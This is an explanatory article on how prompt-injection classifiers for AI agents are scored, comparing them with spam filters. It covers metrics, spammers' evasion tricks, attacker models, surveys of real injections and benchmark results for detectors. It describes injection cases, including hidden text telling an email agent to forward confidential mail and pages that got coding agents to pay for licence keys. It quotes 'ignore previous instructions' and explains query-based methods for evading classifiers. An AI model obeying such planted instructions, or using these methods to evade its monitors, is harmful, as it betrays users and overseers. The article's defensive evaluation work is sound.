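# What detection rates mean for prompt-injection classifiers: lessons from spam and phishing filters

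## Spam filters, injection classifiers and how both are scored

A prompt-injection classifier is a model that scores text for planted instructions before an AI agent acts on it. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as those that search a mailbox, open a web page or send a payment. Much of the text those tools return comes from strangers, any of whom can insert instructions to the agent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines this attack, prompt injection, as instructions in external content that are meant to make the model do something its user did not ask for. Companies that offer these classifiers usually advertise a detection rate, the share of attacks that the classifier flags.

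Email filters came with detection rates long before injection classifiers did. According to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) in *Communications of the ACM*, spam grew from roughly 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007, but only a small fraction of it reached anybody's inbox. Some of it was phishing, in which the sender impersonates a legitimate business to steal passwords or card numbers. Email filtering therefore provides a long record of classifiers that screen text from strangers. The early filters are simple enough to work through by hand, which is the easiest way to see what a classifier's score is.

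### How a learning spam filter scores a message

Commercial filters of the late 1990s let users write their own rules. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, objected that such rules usually give only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence, and that somebody has to keep rewriting them as junk mail changes. Their filter learned from examples. It counted how often each word appeared in junk and in legitimate mail, then used Bayes' theorem to convert the counts into a probability that a new message was junk.

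The method goes by the name of naive Bayes. The naive part is an assumption that, within junk mail and within legitimate mail, each word turns up independently of all the others. This is false ("free" and "money" obviously travel together), and Sahami and colleagues did not think the resulting probabilities very accurate. But the assumption lets the program treat each word as a separate piece of evidence and add the pieces up:

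log-odds of spam = log-odds before reading + the sum, over the words, of log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

The odds are the probability that the message is spam divided by the probability that it is not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive when the message is more likely to be spam than not.

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) published word probabilities from a personal filter trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. The three-word message below uses those values. Graham's formula starts from even odds, so the "before reading" term is zero and only the words affect the score.

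| Word | Probability of spam | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| promotion | 0.990 | 99 | +4.6 |
| valuable | 0.823 | 4.7 | +1.5 |
| sorry | 0.082 | 0.09 | −2.4 |
| Whole message | 0.976 | 41 | +3.7 |

What happens next depends on the threshold, the score above which the filter flags an item. Graham's was a probability of 0.9, or 2.2 in log-odds, so this message goes to the spam folder. Strike out "promotion" and the total drops to −0.9, a probability of about 0.29, and the message gets through. Sahami and colleagues set their threshold at 99.9%, or 6.9 in log-odds, because they thought losing a legitimate email far worse than having to read a junk one. At that setting the full three-word message would get through as well, with the same words and the same score. (All three words come from a real spam in Graham's appendix. The filter used the fifteen most telling words of each message,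 and for that one they combined to 0.9027, so it only just made the cut.)

Later filters kept this design but improved the weights. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately from the counts, whereas methods such as logistic regression adjust all the weights together to make the totals as accurate as possible on the training examples. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman reported that this could halve the amount of spam that got through. Filters still compared the total with a threshold, which operators set so that the filter acted only when a message was almost certainly spam.

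### Where an injection classifier sits

Anthropic gives an example of an attack that an injection classifier has to catch. A user asks an email assistant to read recent mail and draft replies to any meeting requests. One message looks like a vendor's inquiry but contains an instruction to the agent, hidden from the user in white text on a white background, to forward every email with the word "confidential" to an outside address.

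When the agent calls its mail tool, the tool returns the text of the messages, including the hidden sentence in that email. The surrounding software appends this output to the agent's context, the running text the model uses to work out its next step, which also contains the user's request. Liu (2026) points out in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that the model cannot distinguish an instruction from data by its position alone, so a sentence from a tool can redirect it as easily as one the user typed. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only control of something a tool will fetch, such as a calendar entry, a product review or a table cell. An injection is called indirect when a third party plants the text in this way.

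The classifier usually sits between the tools and the context and screens every tool output before it enters the context. OpenAI's article mentions "AI firewalling" as a common name for this. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a different arrangement in Google's browser, where the classifier checks each page while the planning model is already working on it and blocks actions based on content it has flagged. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a ready-made check for developers, screens the tool call that the agent proposes before anything executes, and then screens the output that comes back.

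Some injection classifiers are small models trained only for that task. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is a neural network built on a base of 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which makes it far smaller than the agents it protects. Meta trained it on a mix of harmless web text and prompts, known injections, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. It takes in up to 512 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, so a developer has to split longer documents into segments. It then outputs a score. In the sample code that accompanies *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a text that opens with "Ignore your previous instructions" scores 1.000. The network doesn't add up one fixed weight per word, as a spam filter of 2002 did, but its score is likewise a single number to compare with a threshold.

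The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose model to act as a judge. OpenAI's check gives the model the user's goal and the tool call or output, and the model returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that something is wrong. The example configuration sets the alarm threshold at 0.7. Liu instead asked a model whether the tool output tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. Judges are slower: OpenAI reports a median of about 1.5 seconds per check for its default model, while Meta reports 92 milliseconds for Prompt Guard on a data-centre chip. The two companies measured under different conditions, so the comparison is rough.

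A judge takes longer, but it also sees the user's request. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the tool returns the temperature together with the user's bank balance. The judge flags this output as unrelated to the request. Prompt Guard is not designed to flag it, because it contains no instructions. Meta built Prompt Guard to flag only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, and dropped the previous version's "injection" label as too broad to be useful. Detection rates for the two products therefore measure the detection of different things.

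When a detector flags an output, Liu writes, the deployment ordinarily either drops it or stops the task and asks a human. If the alarm is false, either response can keep the user's task from being completed. PIGuard, one of the detectors Liu tested, gave its maximum score to a banking tool's message that read, in full, "Password updated." An agent that never receives that confirmation cannot finish the job, so Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags even one of its harmless outputs. Other systems respond more gently. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has a judge copy out the injected passage, after which a text-matching step deletes it and passes the rest to the agent. After a detection, Anthropic's classifiers trigger an intervention that steers the model's behaviour. Chrome also asks the user before purchases, payments and messages, as a separate layer of protection.

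### The measures, from one table of counts

Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on a real mailbox. It learned from 2,593 messages that one user had received over a year, and then classified all 222 messages that arrived in the following week, with the threshold at 99.9%. These are the counts:

| | Flagged as junk | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually junk | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Actually legitimate | 3 | 174 | 177 |
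| Total | 39 | 183 | 222 |

Every measure that vendors quote for injection classifiers comes from a table like this, with "injection" in place of "junk".

| Measure | Definition | In this mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also recall, or true-positive rate) | share of attacks that the classifier flags | 36 / 45 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless items that the classifier flags | 3 / 177 = 1.7% |
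| Precision | share of flagged items that are attacks | 36 / 39 = 92% |
| Base rate | share of all screened items that are attacks | 45 / 222 = 20% |

The detection rate uses only the top row and the false-positive rate only the row below it, so neither depends on the base rate, the proportion of mail that is junk. Precision uses a column, which combines both rows, so it changes with the base rate even if the classifier stays the same. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate, probably because both involve false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless mail that gets flagged, while precision is the share of junk in the flagged mail that somebody has to review.

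Each harmless item that the classifier flags is a false alarm, and this mailbox had three. One was a piece of junk mail that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...". The other two were news stories about hype in the search-engine business. A filter that relies on words is prone to flagging text *about* spam, and an injection classifier has the same problem with a security bulletin that quotes an injection. Three is also a very small count, and one false alarm more or less would have changed the false-positive rate by more than half a percentage point.

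Moving the threshold shifts items between the columns in both rows at once. Lowering it lets the filter catch some of the nine missed junk messages, but probably also flags more of the 174 good ones. A detection rate on its own means almost nothing, because a filter that flags everything detects 100% of attacks. Careful vendors fix the false-positive rate first, usually at 1%, and report the detection rate at the threshold that produces it. Some also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, which sums up performance over all thresholds. The AUC can hide large differences in detection at a low false-positive rate. On Meta's own English test of jailbreak detection, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the larger version 2 model 0.998, but at 1% false positives the old model caught 21.2% of the attacks and the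 new one 97.5%.

The attack success rate describes the agent instead of the classifier. It is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, though some tests allow several attempts per task and count a success if any of them works. Shi and colleagues ran an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with injections planted in the data. The attacks achieved 54.5% of the attacker's goals, even though a goal counted as achieved if any one of four wordings worked. An injection that the classifier misses may therefore still fail, and a low attack success rate can be due as much to the agent as to the classifier.

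### An office assistant with round numbers

The measures are easier to reason about with a definite deployment in mind. The company below is invented.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 50,000 |
| Tool outputs per task | 20 |
| Tool outputs screened per day | 1,000,000 |
| Base rate | 1 output in 10,000 carries an injection |
| Advertised detection rate | 99% |
| Advertised false-positive rate | 1% |

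The assistant reads mail, calendars, shared documents and web pages for the company's customers, and a classifier screens every tool output before it enters the context.

The advertised rates are in line with real ones. Besides Meta's 97.5%, OpenAI reports 98.6% detection at 1% false positives for its default judge, and Shi and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, missed 0.13% of contaminated outputs on AgentDojo and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. The base rate is a guess meant to reflect that most of what an office assistant reads is ordinary, and a company would have to measure its own. Test sets have a much higher share of positive cases, which make up 500 of the 1,000 conversations in OpenAI's. Twenty outputs per task is high compared with the benchmarks. Liu replayed 97 AgentDojo tasks and got 339 tool outputs, or about three and a half per task, but working through a full inbox and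 a few attachments would take more calls than that.

### Why spam is the obvious comparison

Spam filters and injection classifiers both work on text whose author wants it to pass and can reword it and try again, as spammers did once filters spread. A program that reads handwritten postcodes has no such opponent, since nobody studies its mistakes to write a 7 that it will read as a 1. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman called spam filtering an example of "adversarial information processing" and expected its methods to carry over to other problems with an active opponent.

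OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens the attack to phishing emails and web scams, but with the AI as the target. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI post saying that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Injections resemble spam, but they can be easier to disguise. Graham was hopeful about filtering because spammers have to deliver a message that appeals to its reader, which limits how much they can disguise it. An injection has to work only on the agent, so it can sit in invisible text or read like dull office correspondence. But a phishing filter and an injection classifier may now have to judge the same message. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's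 AI assistant.

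## How spammers responded to filters, and what to assume about attackers

A detection rate is measured on a particular set of attacks. How long it holds after release depends on who wants to get past the classifier and what resources they have, so a buyer should first write down their assumptions about both. The history of spam is a good guide because some of the people who built the filters measured how spammers responded.

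### What spammers did at Hotmail

Microsoft trained its first spam filter on email that twenty users had collected and labelled by hand, then didn't update it for many months. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman recall that spam was fairly static at the time, and that words such as "sex", "free" and "money" identified it for an extended period. Once filters became common, spammers learned which words to leave out and which harmless ones to add. A detection rate measured in the first few months would have been accurate at the time but wrong later, even if nobody had changed the filter.

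Spam filters looked up the words in a message, so spammers disguised words the filter might recognize. Some replaced a letter with its HTML character code. Readers still saw "free", but the filter received a string outside its vocabulary, because fully processing the HTML of every message took too much computation. This trick appeared in 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail in 2003. It is easy to detect because legitimate mail hardly ever encodes an ordinary letter. Spammers gave it up shortly after Hotmail and others began detecting it, and by 2004 its share was 0%. Other spammers split words with HTML comments or tags that don't show on screen. There are many ways to do this, some of them hard to detect, and the share of spam using this trick rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

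If Hotmail had tested its detector for encoded letters on mail from 2003, it could have caught up to 5% of all spam. In 2004 the detector would have caught almost nothing, because spammers had stopped using encoded letters. It was probably still worth running to keep the trick from coming back, but nobody could have predicted from the 2003 mail how much spam it would catch in 2004.

Spammers could open Hotmail accounts like anyone else. Before a mailing, they might send test messages to their own accounts until they learned how to beat the filter. Some kept watching those accounts during the mailing to see whether messages still arrived. Hotmail deployed certain techniques that had worked well on a broad range of historical mail, and spammers adapted within a week. They directed this effort at Hotmail and other large providers. The same filter might have lasted longer at a small company because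 fewer people would have been trying to beat it.

Image spam went further by putting the sales pitch in a picture of text, which the filter couldn't read. The email's actual text was random and innocuous. Software that reads text in pictures was too slow for mail servers. At first the emails linked to pictures on the web, so many providers blocked most web images. Spammers then embedded the pictures in the email. Because they sent millions of copies of the same picture, providers matched new images against known ones, and spammers responded by randomising the pictures. Some cut them into pieces that came together only when the mail program displayed them. An agent that can look at images has the same gap in its protection if its classifier reads only text, and a detection rate measured on text doesn't reflect that gap.

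### The price of getting past a filter

Graham pointed out that spam must still appeal to its reader, so spammers lose some of that appeal when they disguise a message. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) includes this loss in a game between a filter and a spammer. The paper notes that learning methods already existed for data that change over time, but those methods did not let the change depend on the classifier, and spam changes because of the classifier.

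With the word weights from Graham's filter, a message containing "promotion" and "valuable" gets a log-odds score of 6.1. The threshold is 2.2, so the spammer has to lower the score by 3.9. Deleting "promotion" would lower it enough but would also remove the offer. Adding harmless words is easier because it lowers the score and keeps the offer. The weights of the added words below are invented.

| Word added | Its log-odds | Score of the message |
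|---|---|---|
| (none) | | 6.1 |
| agenda | −1.1 | 5.0 |
| Thursday | −0.9 | 4.1 |
| minutes | −0.8 | 3.3 |
| regards | −0.7 | 2.6 |
| attached | −0.6 | 2.0 |

With the fifth word the message passes, and the sales pitch is intact. Dalvi and colleagues wrote the general problem as an optimisation:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in log-odds ≥ score − threshold

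The spammer goes ahead only if the value of delivery exceeds the smallest total penalty for the changes needed to evade the filter. In the experiments, delivery was worth 20 and each added word carried a penalty of 1, so getting a message through by adding five words would leave a net gain of 15.

The filter's best reply is to work backwards. For each incoming message, it estimates how likely a spammer is to have produced it, by disguise or otherwise:

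P(message | spam) after tampering = the sum of P(original | spam) over all originals that the spammer would turn into this message, plus P(message | spam) if the spammer would have sent it unchanged

The message above looks like disguised spam because it contains sales words and scores just under the threshold. The filter therefore assigns it the probability of the blocked originals it could have been made from, and can flag it.

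Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. These are the numbers of spam messages that got through when a false alarm cost ten times as much as a miss:

| Spammer's move | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
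| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter's detection rate fell from 80% to zero, with the same two false alarms before and after. The second filter recovered almost all of the lost detection when the spammer added words, but less when the spammer used synonyms. It also raised no false alarms against added words, because its formula is based on the assumption that spammers disguise their messages whenever they can, so a message that looks obviously spammy is probably legitimate. Taken literally, the formula would let undisguised spam through. The recovery therefore depends on having guessed the spammer's behaviour correctly.

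Spammers' behavior is harder to guess over repeated rounds. In the simulation, spammers and the filter never reached a stable state, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that spammers added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so spammers dropped them until the filter stopped treating them as suspicious, then used them again. The simulated spammers were rotating through techniques, but Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman were unsure whether real spammers were doing the same or making progress.

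Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, objected that Dalvi and colleagues solved for only one adaptation by each side. They calculated the Nash equilibrium of a similar game, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In that equilibrium, the defender chooses at random among several thresholds, and the attacker imitates normal traffic, choosing among the patterns that benefit it most. OpenAI's example configuration for its injection check, by contrast, has one fixed threshold that anyone can look up.

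Later models also changed who moves first. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) have the filter move first and the spammer respond after observing it, since an email filter is already running when the spammer starts editing messages. They also repeat an earlier argument that the two sides' aims are not exact opposites. A fraudster wants to make money from phished accounts, rather than to make the filter do badly. If the fraudster can make that money more easily elsewhere, there is no reason to attack the filter.

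### How many test messages an attacker needs

The spammer in Dalvi's game knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic, because real attackers have to learn about a filter from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. They set out to find how many experiments an attacker would need.

The simplest attack is to add innocuous words to a spam message. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters. They trained both filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy (equivalent here to logistic regression), on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers. They set both to a false-positive rate of 10%, which is high, but partly because volunteers mislabelled some mail. The number of test messages is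 in brackets.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English text, rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first good words that testing turns up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The best words that testing turns up | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The spammer in the first row never touches the filter. Public collections of news stories or forum posts, compared with an archive of spam, are enough. (Random dictionary words backfired: so much spam already contained them that they made a message look worse.)

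A spammer can test words against a filter by seeing only whether it blocks each message, not the score it assigns. The spammer starts with a legitimate message that passes and changes it word by word into a spam message that doesn't, stopping as soon as the filter blocks it. This gives a message that the filter only just classes as spam. The spammer then adds dictionary words to that message one at a time, and any word that gets it through is a "good word". To find the strongest good words, the spammer also adds a spammy word, so that weaker ones are no longer enough to get the message through.

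In Lowd and Meek's tests, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-positive rate. A buyer comparing detection rates would have picked it, yet a patient spammer could have gotten half of the blocked spam past it by adding nine words. It gave some words very large weights, which improved accuracy on ordinary mail but also let spammers shift a message's score more by adding the right words. In a simulated campaign where the spammer added up to 100 words per message, logistic regression let through over 99% of the spam it had been blocking, and naive Bayes let through 63% or 87%, depending on the word list. Both filters recovered after they were retrained on the disguised messages. Adding random errors to the filter's verdicts looked less promising as a defense, since a spammer can repeat each test and average out the errors.

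Whether 60,000 test emails is too many for an attacker depends on where the filter is used, so the same classifier can be worth attacking in one place and not in another. Lowd and Meek reckoned that 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts.

*Adversarial Learning* studies the harder task of hiding one particular message with as few changes as possible. Lowd and Meek proved that their method never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes. The median attack changed 23 words and took 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes, compared with 10 words and 119,000 test messages against logistic regression. When the attacker tried only the 1,000 most common English words, the medians fell to about 25,000 and 10,000 test messages, but the attacks needed a few more changes.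 The attack failed at the start in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against logistic regression, because no allowed word swap changed the filter's classification. The filter also stayed the same throughout, and Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of today's filter would help against one that is frequently retrained.

### Who is injecting instructions in 2026

Spammers worked to evade filters because delivered spam made them money. So far, most people who plant instructions for AI systems seem to have other motives. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Site operators had placed about 80% of them on their own sites. Many were meant to keep AI systems from using the content or to expose automated visitors,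 and the most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. Across these injections and a smaller set from two other sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. In tests with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance was about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

Google scanned several versions of the same archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to win recommendations for a business, and notices to keep AI agents away (*AI threats in the wild*, 2026). Few injections tried to steal data, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. But the number of injections it classified as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

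Both searches began with stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would have missed an injection written like an ordinary business email. They are good evidence that careless injections are common, but only weak evidence that careful ones are rare.

Some of the people writing prompt injections are certainly criminals. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page for "military glasses" with hidden text telling an AI ad reviewer to approve the advertisement. This resembles spammers' attempts to get past filters, except that the filter can now follow instructions in the text it checks. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) calls it the first known case of its kind, but reports no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*,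 describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a page posing as documentation for a programming library contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 models, and the agent made the payment with four of them.

Criminals can also buy tools for this. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (2026) found subscriptions on closed forums, from about $150 a month, for software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Even so, most criminals had not changed their methods. Proofpoint speculates that this is because tricking people still works very well. That fits Dalvi's game, in which an attacker makes a change only if the gain exceeds the cost. Google expects injection to become more worthwhile as more capable agents become more valuable targets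 and automation makes attacks cheaper.

People who are skilled at prompt injection may not be criminals either. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cloud company had been sending agents prompts designed to extract local data and operating instructions, as a measure against abuse. Alibaba Cloud said it would stop.

A classifier that does well on the injections of 2026 may therefore be in the same position as Microsoft's first spam filter in its early months, because most people writing injections have not yet had a reason to study the classifier.

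### Describing the attacker

Five questions cover most of what mattered in the history of spam filtering. The right-hand column answers them for the invented office assistant, assuming that anyone can become a customer and anyone can obtain the classifier.

| Question | Spammer against Hotmail | Attacker against the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What do they know? | The filter weighs words, but the weights are secret | Potentially everything about the classifier |
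| What feedback do they get? | Delivered or blocked, in a test account | The exact score from their own copy, and the agent's behaviour in a test account |
| How many attempts can they afford? | Tens of thousands before a large mailing | Almost unlimited on their own copy, fewer on the live service |
| What does an attempt cost? | A test email, and perhaps a weaker sales pitch | A fraction of a second of computing, or one email to themselves |
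| Can they reuse a success? | Across millions of inboxes, until matching systems recognise the message | Across all customers, and other companies with the same classifier |

The first two answers largely determine the third. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, distinguish attackers who have the model itself, attackers who see its confidence score, and attackers who see only the verdict. Lowd and Meek's spammers saw only the verdict. Meta publishes Prompt Guard for download, so an attacker can have the model and the score as well. At the 92 milliseconds per check that Meta reports, the 68,987 tests of the most expensive word search would take less than two hours, and nobody at the office-assistant company would see any of them. (An injection classifier is not a list of word weights, so the number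 of tests it takes could be quite different.)

Feedback from the live service is less informative. An attacker who emails an injection to a stranger learns that it worked if the confidential mail arrives. If nothing arrives, the classifier may have caught the injection, the agent may have ignored it, or the stranger may not use the assistant. Attackers can remove most of that doubt by testing on their own accounts, as spammers did at Hotmail, but this leaves traces that the company could look for.

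Disguising an attack can make it less effective, which makes it harder for an attacker to succeed. Rosenberg and colleagues stress that altered malware still has to run. Similarly, an altered injection still has to get the agent to follow it, and rewording that gets past the classifier may make the instruction too vague to follow. Attackers who test only on their own copy of the classifier won't notice this, so they also need to test on an agent.

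Attackers who earn little per victim depend most on reusing the same text. Email providers made reuse harder by matching new mail against known spam, which forced spammers to randomise each copy. The 54 templates suggest that similar matching would catch most of today's web injections. It would do little against an attacker with a single target, because one injection that makes an agent forward a company's confidential mail could justify months of work.

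The same classifier can face very different attackers, so a buyer may need more than one description of the attacker. A site owner who pastes in a well-known template knows nothing about the classifier, gets no feedback and doesn't try again, so a detection rate measured on known templates is a fair forecast for that person. The same rate applies only to the first attempt by someone who has a customer account and a copy of the classifier and is targeting a particular company.

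## Check what the published score was measured on

A detection rate can mislead even before attackers adapt to the classifier, because a classifier may do well on its test set and badly on the text an agent reads. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports a detection rate of 99.74% for a widely downloaded classifier, here called ProtectAI v2. The company tested the classifier on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used for training. Precision was 91.59%, and accuracy, the share of all prompts classified correctly, was 95.25%.

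The model card gives no false-positive rate, but we can calculate it from the other three figures. Those figures are consistent only if about 10,090 of the prompts were attacks and 9,910 were harmless. In that case, the classifier flagged about 10,060 attacks, and its precision of 91.59% implies that it also flagged about 920 harmless prompts. That is a false-positive rate of 9.3%, far above the 1% at which careful vendors report detection.

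Liu ran the same classifier on simulated tool outputs. At its default threshold, it flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of them, it caught 0.5% of the injections. Both sets of figures can be correct because one was measured on prompts and the other on the records, lists and confirmations that tools return to an agent.

### Testing on what an agent reads

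Liu tested fifteen detectors and two general-purpose models acting as judges. In such a test, it is hard to know for certain which tool outputs are harmless. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its simulated tasks. Liu ran those calls without a model and without planting anything in the data, so all 339 outputs were harmless by construction.

To get injected outputs, Liu put one of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks everywhere an attacker could write, repeated the same calls, and compared each output with its clean version. Liu labelled the outputs that differed as injected and the rest as harmless. Three attack wordings gave 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long passages into new lines when it formats an output, so the search missed every copy of one attack and labelled those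 outputs harmless. Any detector that caught them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Replaying its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu created 584 injected outputs by appending instructions from another collection, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third test used BIPIA, a common benchmark for comparing detectors. BIPIA inserts instructions into emails, tables and programming answers.

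These are the results for seven of the detectors and both judges. The three detection rates are at 1% false positives, and the last two columns use each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | Detection, BIPIA | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
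| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 28.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | – | – |

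Liu chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless items as the test. This makes the detectors look better than they would in practice, because a company has to choose its threshold before seeing the inputs it will screen.

### Detection rankings change, false alarms mostly don't

A buyer who had seen only BIPIA results would have chosen PIGuard. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, which Mozilla.ai published in November 2025, compared open detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables and called PIGuard effective, with detection rates of 96% and 94%. Washington University in St. Louis announced that PIGuard had taken the top spot in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*.

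That comparison took its attacks from BIPIA but its harmless items from WildGuardMix, an unrelated dataset. The published precision and detection rates imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of those harmless prompts. When Liu used BIPIA's own harmless documents instead, PIGuard flagged 0.2% of them at its default threshold. (Mozilla.ai's precision was 79% for emails and 88% for tables, although the harmless prompts were the same. There were simply twice as many attacks in the table test.)

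To measure how well one ranking predicts another, Liu used Kendall's τ, which has nothing to do with τ-bench. It takes every possible pair of detectors and checks whether both tests put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Of the 105 possible pairs of the fifteen detectors, BIPIA and AgentDojo put 53 in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, so τ is 1/105, or 0.01. Knowing which of two detectors did better on BIPIA was about as useful as a coin toss for predicting which did better on AgentDojo. For the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, τ was 0.28, with 67 pairs in the same order and 38 in the opposite order. For BIPIA and τ-bench, it was 0.31. With only fifteen detectors, none of these values is statistically distinguishable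 from zero, though a moderate relationship between the two agent benchmarks could still exist.

False-positive rates were much more consistent. Kendall's τ between the AgentDojo and τ-bench rankings was 0.67, so roughly five in six pairs of classifiers kept their order. But false alarms on ordinary text didn't predict false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A company that tested it on a few thousand old emails would have concluded that it was safe to deploy.

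The share of AgentDojo tasks blocked is even higher, because each task has about 3.5 outputs and one false alarm is enough to block it. If ProtectAI v2 flagged each output independently with probability 0.301, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.699^3.5, or about 71%. Liu measured 69.1%. The same calculation for PIGuard also gives about 71%, but the measured figure was 59.8%, so its false alarms must have been more concentrated in certain tasks.

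### What the detectors had trained on

Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Of the 75 text attacks in the training half, 65 appear word for word in PIGuard's data. None of the text attacks in the test half do.

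The 95.1% is a fair score by the usual standard, since it comes only from test-half attacks. But adding the training-half attacks raised it to just 97.9%. The same generator produced both halves, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of documents. PIGuard's training data also includes 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. So a test set can be very close to a detector's training data even if it contains no attacks copied from it.

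PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu planted the attacks in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. These results give no sign that training on an attack's wording helped once the surrounding text was new, though nine attacks is a small sample.

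Horizon-Labs, by contrast, trained on data that includes five public datasets of injections in documents and tool responses, and Liu found none of the tests' attacks in them. It still led both agent benchmarks, with no false alarms on AgentDojo and a 0.7% false-alarm rate on τ-bench. Its 37.7% on BIPIA shows that its performance also depends on the kind of input.

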